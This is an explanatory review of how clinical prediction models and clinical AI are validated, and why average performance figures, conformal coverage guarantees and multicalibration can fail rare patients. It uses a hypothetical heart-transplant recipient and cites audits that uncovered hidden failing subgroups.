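# Validating clinical AI recommendations for patients unlike the validation population

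## How clinical models are validated and which patients fall outside

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts from a patient's record, such as age, symptoms, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Some models are regression equations with a few terms, while others are built with machine learning and are called clinical AI. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and report that very few models reach routine use.

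Researchers have to validate a clinical model before doctors rely on it. They run it on a sample of patients whose outcomes they already know, called the validation population, and compare its output with what happened. The results are averages over that population. Doctors then use the model on individual patients, a few of whom have a rare disease or an unusual presentation that the sample hardly contained. The averages may be a poor guide to how well the model works for them.

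### From recorded data to a recommendation

Most current models are built with supervised learning. Developers collect examples in which each patient has input data and a label, such as diabetic or not, and an algorithm searches for a mapping from the inputs to the labels (Liu, Estiri and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation*). These examples are the development data. The mapping usually captures associations rather than causes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that uses hair colour to predict heart attacks because people with grey hair have more of them. This works well enough across a population but fails for a thirty-year-old who went grey early.

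A heart-attack model from 2026 shows the steps. Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, built it to find the kind of heart attack that lacks the most obvious sign on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Its inputs are age, sex, the time since chest pain began, a blood test of kidney function, four ECG findings and the blood concentration of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The algorithm grows a series of decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of questions about the inputs that ends in a number, and each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. For a new patient the numbers from all the trees add up to a score *s*, on the scale of log odds, and a fixed function turns the score into a probability:

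*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −2.2 gives 10% and a score of −3.9 gives 2%.

The recommendation comes from cut-offs on that probability. Champetier and colleagues set a low cut-off for ruling out a heart attack, aiming to miss no more than 1% of heart attacks. They set a high cut-off for ruling one in, aiming for at least 70% of the patients above it to have a heart attack. Patients between the two cut-offs are neither ruled out nor ruled in.

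### What the performance measures count

Four measures describe how well a model sorts patients into high and low risk. For example, an emergency department might have 100 patients, 10 of whom are having a heart attack. A model puts 27 of the 100 patients at high risk, including 9 of the 10 who are having a heart attack, and the other 73 at low risk.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) test ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. They count any probability of 10% or more as high risk. This cut-off reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary major operations are acceptable for each one that treats a cancer.

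| Measure | What it asks | 100 invented patients | 894 women with an ovarian tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of those with the condition, how many are at high risk by the model? | 9 of 10 (90%) | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| Specificity | Of those without it, how many are at low risk? | 72 of 90 (80%) | 296 of 460 (64%) |
| Positive predictive value | Of those at high risk, how many have it? | 9 of 27 (33%) | 414 of 578 (72%) |
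| Negative predictive value | Of those at low risk, how many are free of it? | 72 of 73 (99%) | 296 of 316 (94%) |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose outcome is known, but nobody knows the outcome at the bedside. Predictive values give the chance that a patient with a given model result has or doesn't have the condition. That is closer to what a doctor wants to know, but it depends on how common the condition is. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDE-ACS, a heart-attack model developed on 10,038 patients in Scotland. Its positive predictive value for a high score was 75.5% where 13% of patients were having a heart attack. In an American group where 4% were, it was 61.5%, although specificity was no worse.

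The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it, and needs no cut-off. For example, 2 patients with a heart attack and 5 without can form 10 pairs that each contain one patient from each group. If the patient with the heart attack has the higher predicted risk in 9 of the 10 pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the cut-off for major surgery.

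Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. If 50 patients each receive a predicted risk of 10%, about 5 of them should turn out to have the condition; if 10 do, the model understates the risk in that group. The comparison has to use groups because we can observe whether a person had the event, but not that person's probability of having it (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*). ADNEX ranked the women well but was badly calibrated, with 23% more cancers than its probabilities predicted. A stricter standard would require predicted and observed risks to match for every combination of inputs. Van Calster and colleagues call that practically unachievable, so a model can be right about the whole group at 10% but wrong about a few unusual patients in it.

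### Internal and external validation

Testing a model on the patients used to develop it overstates its performance. Collins and colleagues showed the size of this effect by fitting models to random subsets of a trial of 20,207 injured patients. With small subsets, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, whereas a model fitted to the whole trial had an AUROC of 0.815.

Internal validation corrects for this optimism using only patients from the original population. Researchers may split the patients at random, build the model on one part and test it on the other. In cross-validation, they divide the patients into, for example, ten groups, build a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. In bootstrapping, they draw many resamples from the data, rebuild the model on each, and estimate how much better it performs on that resample than on the full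 data set. Collins and colleagues advise against the random split because it wastes data when there are few patients and adds little when there are many. It is still common, and Champetier and colleagues used it to build their model on 80% of patients and test it on the other 20%.

External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another period (temporal validation) or another place (geographical validation). It assesses reproducibility if the new patients resemble the original ones, and transportability if the population or setting differs on purpose, in which case Riley and colleagues expect performance to change. The size of the change varies considerably. Champetier and colleagues' single-troponin model had an AUROC of 0.94 in internal validation and 0.91 at a hospital in Heidelberg. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviewed models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery.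 On outside patients, one model's AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782 and another's from 0.738 to 0.730. Only 15 of the 45 studies in that review included a strict test in a later period, at another centre or by independent investigators, and 9 explicitly analysed calibration.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no number of such tests can prove a model valid, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. In one ovarian-tumour study they cite, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. They recommend validating models in many places and repeating this over the years. This helps a hospital decide whether to adopt a model, but it helps less with a patient whose characteristics are rare at every hospital, because another five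 thousand typical patients add almost no information about her.

Entry rules can keep some patients out of a study altogether. Champetier and colleagues built their model from studies that recruited people with acute chest discomfort. They then excluded anyone who was on dialysis or had no recorded time since chest pain began. In the external validation of CoDE-ACS, 99% of the 10,286 patients had chest pain.

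### A patient with a transplanted heart

A hypothetical 56-year-old woman who had a heart transplant seven years ago arrives at an emergency department breathless but without chest pain. Her ECG and first troponin test are unremarkable. The department's model estimates a 2% probability that she is having a heart attack and labels her low risk.

Surgeons cannot transplant a heart without cutting its nerves. According to Galeone, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac Denervation and Reinnervation After Heart Transplantation*, this stops pain signals and so removes typical angina, the chest pain that occurs when heart muscle is short of blood. The new heart's arteries also narrow in 30% of patients by five years and 50% by ten. Without pain to warn them, these patients often have an acute loss of blood supply to the heart, lose pumping function or die suddenly. *Spontaneous Coronary Artery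 Dissection in a Transplanted Heart* describes a real case similar to the invented one. A 37-year-old man came to a clinic a year after his transplant, breathless on exertion but without chest pain, and had a torn coronary artery.

The emergency-medicine teaching site RCEMLearning describes a minority of transplant recipients who still feel ischaemic chest pain. Galeone and colleagues report that some nerves grow back in 40% to 70% of recipients, though never completely, and less in those with narrowed arteries. Chest pain in a recipient would therefore still be a meaningful sign of ischaemia, but its absence does very little to rule ischaemia out.

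The score underestimates the woman's risk because it subtracts too much for her lack of pain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rest of her data add up to −2.2, a risk of 10%. Most people having a heart attack in the development data felt pain, so the model subtracts 1.7 when pain is absent, which lowers her score to −3.9 and her risk to 2%. That subtraction was justified for those patients, but for her it should be close to zero, which would leave the estimate near 10% before accounting for the disease in her graft's arteries.

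Real models are somewhat more complex. CoDE-ACS takes the presence of chest pain as an input, and neither it nor the model from Champetier and colleagues includes a transplant among its inputs. But both rely heavily on troponin, so a high value could raise her score even if she feels no pain. The danger is greatest early, before troponin has risen, and RCEMLearning warns that without pain it is hard to tell when the attack began. *Care of Adult Heart Transplant Recipients by the Primary Care Provider* recommends a prompt ECG and cardiac blood tests for any recipient in an emergency room, in close consultation with the transplant centre.

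### Four ways to be unlike the validation population

Software can compare a new patient's inputs with the development data and warn when they look unfamiliar. Whether that helps depends on why the patient is different. The check uses only the inputs, so it can flag unusual ones but cannot detect when familiar inputs now go with a different probability of the outcome.

*Myocardial infarction in an adult with cystic fibrosis* is a case report of a woman with a heart and lung transplant who had a heart attack although she did not smoke and had neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. If a model had fields for cystic fibrosis and transplantation, perhaps nobody in the development data would share her combination of values. She would then be an out-of-distribution patient, one whose recorded data are rare in the development data or absent from them. An input check can detect this if it examines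 her values together, but it may miss it if it examines them one at a time, because many of them are ordinary.

**The model may never receive a decisive fact about the patient.** Without a transplant field, the invented recipient is entered as a breathless woman in her fifties with no chest pain. In the Scottish development data for CoDE-ACS, 14% of patients whose first troponin was normal and 30% of those whose first troponin was raised had no pain. A transplanted heart beats faster at rest, but a quarter of the patients with raised troponin had a pulse of 99 or more, so a fast pulse would hardly stand out either. An input check against these data would probably pass her. A check against the external validation population, where almost everyone had pain, might raise a warning about her symptoms, but it would not reveal the transplant. Adding a transplant field would show that she is a rare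 case, but it would do little to improve the estimate if the development data included only a handful of recipients.

**Concept shift.** In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because it was raising false alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept shift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines as a change in the probability of an outcome given the inputs while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. A temperature of 39°C looked the same as it had a year earlier, so an input check on one feverish patient would have found nothing. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Causal Framework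 for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that several things tend to shift at once in practice, and the mix of patients at Michigan had changed too. Monitoring inputs in bulk might have detected that change, but it would not have shown which patients' predictions were wrong.

Butler and colleagues also note that a hidden variable can look the same in the data as a real change in the disease process. The transplant recipient fits that description because her inputs are familiar but her risk differs from what they usually indicate. In practice, a clinician can explain the gap by asking one question about her medical history, whereas at Michigan in 2020, what fever indicated had changed for patients in general.

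Patients can fall outside the validation population because a device measures them differently. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from light passed through a finger. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports that five models gave readings 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same true oxygen level. The teaching case *The Silent Saboteur* cites a study in which 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients with readings of 92% to 96% had a true level below 88%. A check for unusual inputs cannot identify these patients, because a reading such as 94% is ordinary.

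Differences in equipment are easier to catch when the record names the device. Champetier and colleagues built their model on a single manufacturer's troponin test because results from different tests do not agree well, so checking the test's name would flag a result from another manufacturer even if the number looked normal. A model's performance can depend more on the device than on the patient. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays whose AUROC was 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were alike in age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain, it dropped to 0.67, and when they also matched hospital details such as the make of scanner, it dropped to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Changes in record-keeping software can also affect performance. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care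 that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed the program that stored its measurements. The model worked across both programs after its developers altered the form of the inputs.

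## What statistical theory says about applying an average to one patient

A model can be wrong about every heart-transplant recipient it assesses and still look excellent in a validation study, because overall accuracy is a weighted average. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the shares of patients in each group, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the model's accuracy in each group, then

overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

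Suppose a validation study includes 10,000 emergency patients, 20 of whom have a transplanted heart, and the model is right about 95% of the other 9,980. The transplant recipients have a weight of 0.002 in the overall accuracy, which is 95.01% if the model is right about all 20 of them and 94.81% if it is wrong about all 20. This difference of 0.2 percentage points is smaller than the 95% margin of error, which is about 0.4 points in either direction for an accuracy of 95% measured on 10,000 patients.

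The obvious remedy is to report the recipients' results separately, but 20 patients are too few to prove much. Even if the model made no errors on them, its true error rate among recipients could be 5%, since a model with that rate would make no errors on 20 patients 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate that would produce such a good result only 5% of the time. Here that rate solves (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 13.9%, or about one recipient in seven. With no errors on 100 recipients, the limit would fall to 3%, and reaching 1% would take about 300. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the general form of this bound, which also handles samples with some errors.

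The miss rate for heart attacks is even more uncertain, because only recipients who are having one count towards it. If 2 of the 20 recipients were having heart attacks and the model caught both, the true miss rate could still be as high as 78%. To confirm that the model meets Champetier and colleagues' 1% limit among transplant recipients, researchers would need about 300 recipients with heart attacks and no misses. At 2 such recipients per 10,000 people, the study would need 1.5 million people.

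### One patient, many groups

Even a large study of transplant recipients would not settle which group's heart attack frequency to use as the invented patient's risk. She is a transplant recipient, but she is also a woman of 56, a breathless patient without chest pain, and someone seven years past her operation. Each description puts her in a different group, and heart attacks may be more common in some of these groups than in others. The group we use is her reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it is the reference class problem.

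The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that every probability is a frequency in some class of events. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his book *Experience and Prediction*, he considers a physician who says a patient with tuberculosis will very probably die. Reichenbach takes the physician to be stating how often similar cases end in death. He then raises the objection that the patient may be a close friend, and we want to know the friend's own chance, whatever happened to other people. He doesn't accept this objection, partly because a single outcome cannot test a probability. If someone gives a die a 5/6 chance of landing above 1 and it lands on 1, the estimate may still have been right.

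*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Reichenbach's rule for choosing which class's statistics to apply to one person, which is to use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". His example is a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, who belongs both to the class of men of forty and to the class of people with tuberculosis. The rule works when one class sits inside another, but it fails when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of breathless women in their fifties without chest pain are having a heart attack, and 12% of transplant recipients who come to emergency departments are. For a patient who belongs to both classes, the rule can't choose between 2% and 12%, because neither class contains the other and a hospital may have seen only two patients like her.

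Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as the frequency view, so treating a probability as a doctor's degree of belief about this patient does not avoid it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees and locates the difficulty in deciding which objective facts should constrain a person's degree of belief. For example, one doctor could put the probability at 2% and another at 12%, and both could cite real data.

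In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers how to estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An analyst might use the death rate among people of the same age, sex, smoking habits, diet and exercise. That rate depends on which characteristics the analyst picked, and it ignores anything else the analyst knows about Sam. Adding more characteristics doesn't obviously help, because there is little evidence that the rate stabilizes as the description gets more detailed, and the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam.

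Dawid's condition for applying a group's frequency to one member is that the members are exchangeable. They are exchangeable for a doctor if she could swap any two of them without changing what she expects of either. This depends on what she knows, so a new fact can end it. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. A teacher who knows nothing about the individual students can reasonably use the class's failure rate as Karl's risk. Once she learns that Karl is unusually bright, she no longer can, even though the rate is still correct for the class.

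Dawid also tries the opposite direction, starting from individual forecasts and asking what would make them acceptable. A weather forecaster's probabilities should match the frequency of rain over all days, over the days when she said 30%, and over any other set of days chosen using the information she had, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Any two forecasters who pass this test using the same information must end up giving nearly the same probabilities, so the information almost fixes the individual risks, but only in the long run. A forecaster could change her numbers for any finite list of days and still pass, so the test never settles the risk for one particular day or patient.

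A group's frequency is an average of its members' risks, and one cannot tell from the outcomes how those risks are spread. Imrey and Dawid (2015) make this point about predictions of violent crime in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. A 10% frequency might come from a hundred people who each had a 10% risk, or from ten who were certain to have the event and ninety who were safe. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, concludes that there is no unique way to distribute risk among individuals, and notes that valid prediction methods often give the same person very different figures. The same problem applies to clinical AI, because a model's risk for a patient is the frequency among people with the same inputs. A developer who chooses different inputs therefore chooses a different reference class, as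 Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They also trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer and found large differences between the models' risk estimates for the same woman.

When two models disagree about many people, outcome data can partly resolve the disagreement. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe a procedure that takes the patients on whom the models differ by more than some tolerance and splits them by which model gives the higher risk. At least one of the two groups is large enough to check against actual outcomes. The models' average predictions for that group are far apart, so at least one model must be wrong on average, and correcting it lowers its squared error. Repeating these steps brings the models' predictions closer together. Roth and Tolbert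 estimate that about 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, would make two reasonably good models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of people.

The procedure is useful to a hospital choosing between two models, but the models may still disagree about the other 5% of patients. In a population of 10,000, that is 500 people, who could include all 20 transplant recipients. Roth and Tolbert say plainly that the procedure cannot solve the problem for a single individual.

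### How conformal prediction works

If nobody can pin down one patient's risk, a model might at least admit how unsure it is. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this. It replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the truth. That frequency is called coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common "split" version. For 90% coverage it goes as follows:

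1. Divide past patients into two parts and build the model on one part only.
2. Run the model on the remaining *n* patients, the calibration set, and give each a score for how badly the model did. If the outcome is a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, the score is the distance between prediction and result. If it is yes or no, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
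3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new patient, include in the set every answer whose score would be *q* or less.

With 99 calibration patients, the rank is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.6. The set then includes every answer with a predicted probability of at least 40%. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% gets both "heart attack" and "no heart attack", so the prediction is inconclusive. The transplant recipient, whose predicted risk is 2%, gets only "no heart attack".

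The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score, which nobody can calculate yet, among the 99 calibration scores. If she comes from the same population as the calibration patients, her score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds for any model and any data distribution as long as the patients are exchangeable, although a bad model produces high scores and therefore large sets.

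But the 90% is an average over all patients. Barber and colleagues give the example of a method whose intervals are never right for patients under 25 but which still has 95% coverage overall, because its intervals for older patients are right slightly more than 95% of the time. Vovk gives the example of a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women, and says both could reasonably object to the 5%. When the group is rare, the imbalance can be almost invisible. If 0.2% of patients are transplant recipients and the sets are wrong for every one of them, 90.2% coverage among everyone else is enough to keep overall coverage at 90%.

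Errors also tend to be concentrated among rare patients. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows this with two unrelated quantities that both follow a bell curve. The smallest region that contains 90% of the points is a disc around the centre. If the disc is used to predict the second quantity from the first, it gives a wide range for people with a typical first value and a very narrow one for people whose first value is near the disc's edge. The second quantity varies just as much in both groups, so the narrow range misses more often. A method that makes its prediction ranges as small as possible on average does so by making them too narrow for rare patients.

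### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each individual

A patient would want 90% coverage for people with exactly her inputs. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can provide this in a useful form without assumptions about how the data arise. For a numerical outcome, the prediction interval has to be infinitely long. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether she is having a heart attack, Vovk showed that each answer must appear in the prediction set at least 90% of the time. The set therefore contains both answers, which tells the patient nothing, at least 80% of the time.

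Comparing the ordinary world with an imaginary one shows why. The two are identical except that in the imaginary world, everyone whose inputs are almost exactly the same as this patient's has a heart attack. If "almost exactly" is strict enough, a sample of 10,000 past patients will contain nobody like that in either world, so the data look the same and the method gives her the same set. In the imaginary world, that set must include "heart attack" at least 90% of the time. It must therefore do so in the ordinary world too, even if people with her inputs never have heart attacks there. The same argument, using an imaginary world in which these people never have heart attacks, shows that the set must also include "no heart attack" at least 90% of the time.

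The result applies to patients whose exact inputs have no chance of turning up again. If a model used only ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and with enough data researchers could calibrate on each one separately. Real records contain ages, pulse rates and troponin concentrations. Hospitals round these numbers, so repeats are possible, but nobody could collect enough repeats of most combinations.

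Individual coverage can also be approximated under added assumptions. If patients with similar inputs have similar risks, their data can be used in place of the missing duplicates. Lei and Wasserman built a method whose coverage, under this kind of assumption, approaches the target for each individual as the sample grows. The assumption is sensible for patients with troponin levels of 11 and 12, but much less safe for otherwise similar patients with and without a transplant, because a transplant changes what the absence of pain means.

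Individual coverage would be limited even if it were possible, because it means coverage across people with the same *recorded* inputs. If the model has no transplant field, nearly all of those people are women with their own hearts. A method could therefore achieve individual coverage and still be wrong about every transplant recipient.

Barber and colleagues asked whether it would be easier to meet a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is chosen. A crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of all patients then get an interval that misses the true value, and even if all of them belong to the same tenth of the population, the error rate in that tenth is 5%. This method makes the intervals much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. To guarantee 90% coverage in every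 group as small as the transplant recipients, who are 0.2% of patients, the crude method would need 99.98% coverage overall. It would take at least 4,999 calibration patients to produce a finite interval, and with exactly that number the interval would be as wide as the worst error among them.

Researchers have since looked for definitions that avoid the theorem. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) says they can "partially" bypass the result. It lists options including coverage within chosen groups, coverage among patients who share the same true outcome, and coverage that is correct on average under chosen weightings of the patients. All of these still average over patients in some way instead of applying to an individual.

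### Guarantees for groups

Coverage within groups is possible if someone defines the groups in advance. The method is the same as before, except that the new patient's score is compared only with those of calibration patients in her own group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. If the groups are transplant recipients and everyone else, each group has its own *q*, and the 90% coverage holds for each.

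The group needs at least nine calibration patients for 90% coverage. With eight, the required rank is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth score. Barber and colleagues treat the missing score as infinite, so the set includes every answer. With nine patients, the rank is exactly 9 and *q* is the largest score in the group. The minimum rises to 19 patients for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

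Meeting the minimum does not make the result reliable, because the 90% is also an average over the calibration samples that a hospital might have happened to collect. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that one fixed sample gives a coverage somewhat above or below the target, and recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that with small samples the real figure is often far below the promised one. The size of the problem follows from the same counting of ranks:

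| Calibration patients in the group | Score used for 90% coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None available, so the set includes every answer | 0% |
| 9 | The largest | 13% |
| 20 | 19th of 20 | 7% |
| 100 | 91st of 100 | 0.2% |

Software can hide this by using the largest available score when the required one doesn't exist. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, considers this case. Coverage in a group of *n* patients falls to *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 80% for a group of four, though the stated coverage is still 90%. Using one *q* for everybody instead gives too little coverage to groups in which the model makes unusually large errors. The audit's own method calibrates by group but pools data and sets a floor.

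Choosing the groups raises the reference class problem again. Broad groups have plenty of calibration patients but mix the transplant recipient with people unlike her, while narrow groups have too few patients. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes the same trade-off in methods that use a patient's nearest neighbours instead of fixed groups. If such a method guards against the worst nearby group, its prediction sets may become too large to be useful, particularly where data are scarce.

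A doctor would probably want coverage among recipients who are actually having a heart attack, since that limits missed cases. Vovk's method allows this because the true outcome can be part of a group's definition. The nine patients must then all be recipients with heart attacks, but the study of 10,000 had only two such patients.

**Multicalibration** applies a similar idea to predicted risks by requiring a model to be calibrated within every group on a list as well as overall. The groups may overlap, so the same model can be right on average for women, for people over 50 and for transplant recipients. The algorithm Roth and Tolbert describe looks for a group in which the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a tolerance ε, adjusts the predictions for that group, and repeats until it finds none. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, so the process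 has to end, and making the model fair to the groups does not reduce its overall accuracy.

Researchers long did not know exactly how much data this needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that the number of patients grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the error tolerance, apart from slowly growing factors. Ordinary calibration needs 1/ε², and the original 2018 multicalibration algorithm needed 1/ε⁷. At a tolerance of 0.05, and ignoring constants, that means 8,000 patients for multicalibration, 400 for ordinary calibration and 1.28 billion for the 2018 algorithm. If the list of groups is short and fixed, the number needed grows only as 1/ε², because developers can use the observed frequency for each combination of groups. However, ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and developers need patients in each one.

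This is progress for large groups, but it does little for very small ones. The error measure in that proof weights each group by its size. Transplant recipients are 0.2% of patients, so they can add at most 0.002 to the error, and a model that is completely wrong about them still meets a tolerance of 0.05. Roth and Tolbert define error without this weighting, and their method needs more data as the rarest group gets rarer. Researchers need up to 400 transplant recipients to estimate how often recipients have heart attacks to within about 5 percentage points. An ordinary emergency department would have to record 200,000 patients to find that many, so a registry of transplant patients would be a better source.

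### The case for acting on the average

Doctors have to make a decision even when a patient's risk is uncertain, and there is a good argument for following the model anyway. Barreñada and colleagues show how uncertain individual risks are, but conclude that a model's usefulness at the population level is enough to justify a strategy based on it. They think medicine may have to accept that two equally useful models can recommend different treatments for the same patient.

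Suppose a hospital is willing to test up to nine patients unnecessarily to find one heart attack, so testing becomes worthwhile at a risk of 10%. Suppose also that the model gives 5,000 patients a risk of 2%, and 100 of them are having a heart attack. Testing all 5,000 would find those 100, but 4,900 patients would be tested unnecessarily, when the hospital would accept only 900. Some of these patients surely have a much higher risk than 2%, but if the doctor can't tell which, testing a random few has the same poor ratio, on average, as testing everyone. No policy that uses only the model's output does better than testing none of them.

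Dawid reaches the same conclusion in general terms. People with the same 2% forecast may have different underlying risks, which depend on facts nobody has recorded and average 2% across the group. If the recorded facts are all that anyone has, Dawid sees "nothing of value to be gained" by thinking about the underlying risks.

A patient may feel that this sacrifices her to the average. Barber and colleagues have some sympathy, noting that a person who receives inaccurate information takes no comfort from knowing that someone else's very precise prediction balances it. The strength of her complaint depends on whether anyone could have known that she was different. If no one could, there was no better decision to make for her. But the defence of using the average covers only cases in which nothing more is known about the patient, so it no longer applies if someone could have known.

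If 10 of the same 5,000 patients are transplant recipients, and 2 of those 10 are having a heart attack, the model is still perfectly calibrated at 2% for the whole group, and the risk among the other 4,990 is 1.96%. Testing the 10 recipients finds both heart attacks and leads to 8 unnecessary work-ups, fewer than the 18 the hospital would have accepted. So following the model except for transplant recipients does better *on average* than always following it. Dawid himself concludes that someone who has the deeper information should use it in preference to a cruder average. The argument for averages therefore supports departing from the model here. What is known about a patient also depends partly on the doctor, who can ask about previous operations.

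The defence can also fail when the average comes from a different population. Transplant recipients made up 0.2% of the study of 10,000, but they might make up 20% of patients at a transplant centre. A model that is right for 95% of other patients and wrong for every recipient would be right for only 76% of patients there, and its published accuracy would no longer justify following it for anyone whose transplant status was unknown.

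An additional fact about a patient doesn't always justify an exception to the model, though. Most facts about a person are irrelevant to her heart, and a doctor who made an exception for each one would soon be ignoring the model altogether. Even when a fact is relevant, the data may include too few patients to help. Two heart attacks among 10 recipients is compatible with a true frequency from about 3% to 56%, so these data alone don't show that recipients are above the 10% threshold. Showing that takes other evidence, such as the knowledge that surgeons cut the nerves that carry cardiac pain.

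Dawid warns that forecasts become harder to validate as they use more detail, and that clinicians are often very confident in personal judgements that turn out to be poor. He accepts that it can be worth basing a forecast on a few simple characteristics, which makes it less precise about the individual but possible to check. Any rule for overriding a model has to balance that precision against the ability to check.

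## Audits that find the patient groups in which models fail

A hospital can make an exception for heart-transplant recipients only if somebody has noticed that its model may fail them. Auditors try to find such groups before patients are harmed. They run the model on patients whose outcomes they know, divide the patients into groups and compare its performance in each. Choosing the groups is the hard part, because the patients a model fails may share a trait that nobody has recorded.

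### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If the data do not separate them, a model's good overall result for the label can hide a poor result for one kind of tumour.

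Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, audited a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its developers used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and the model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. He noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. He then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and found that the AUROC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had partly learned to recognize the treatment. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

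A model for detecting hip fractures had a milder version of the problem. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 that ran across the neck of the thigh bone. The size of the gap for subtle fractures is uncertain, because one more miss among the 38 would lower the sensitivity by 2.6 points.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups. Experts can label subtypes in advance, but only the ones they think of. They can also look through a model's errors, as Oakden-Rayner did with the drains, which works if the pattern is visible and common enough to notice. Finally, software can cluster the images by the model's internal representation of them, and an expert can examine the clusters with the most errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the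 low-error cluster, so an expert would probably have spotted the difference. On X-rays of limbs, the clusters barely differed in how often they contained metal implants or worn joints, although the model did much worse on worn joints.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* offers one reason why clustering can miss a group.

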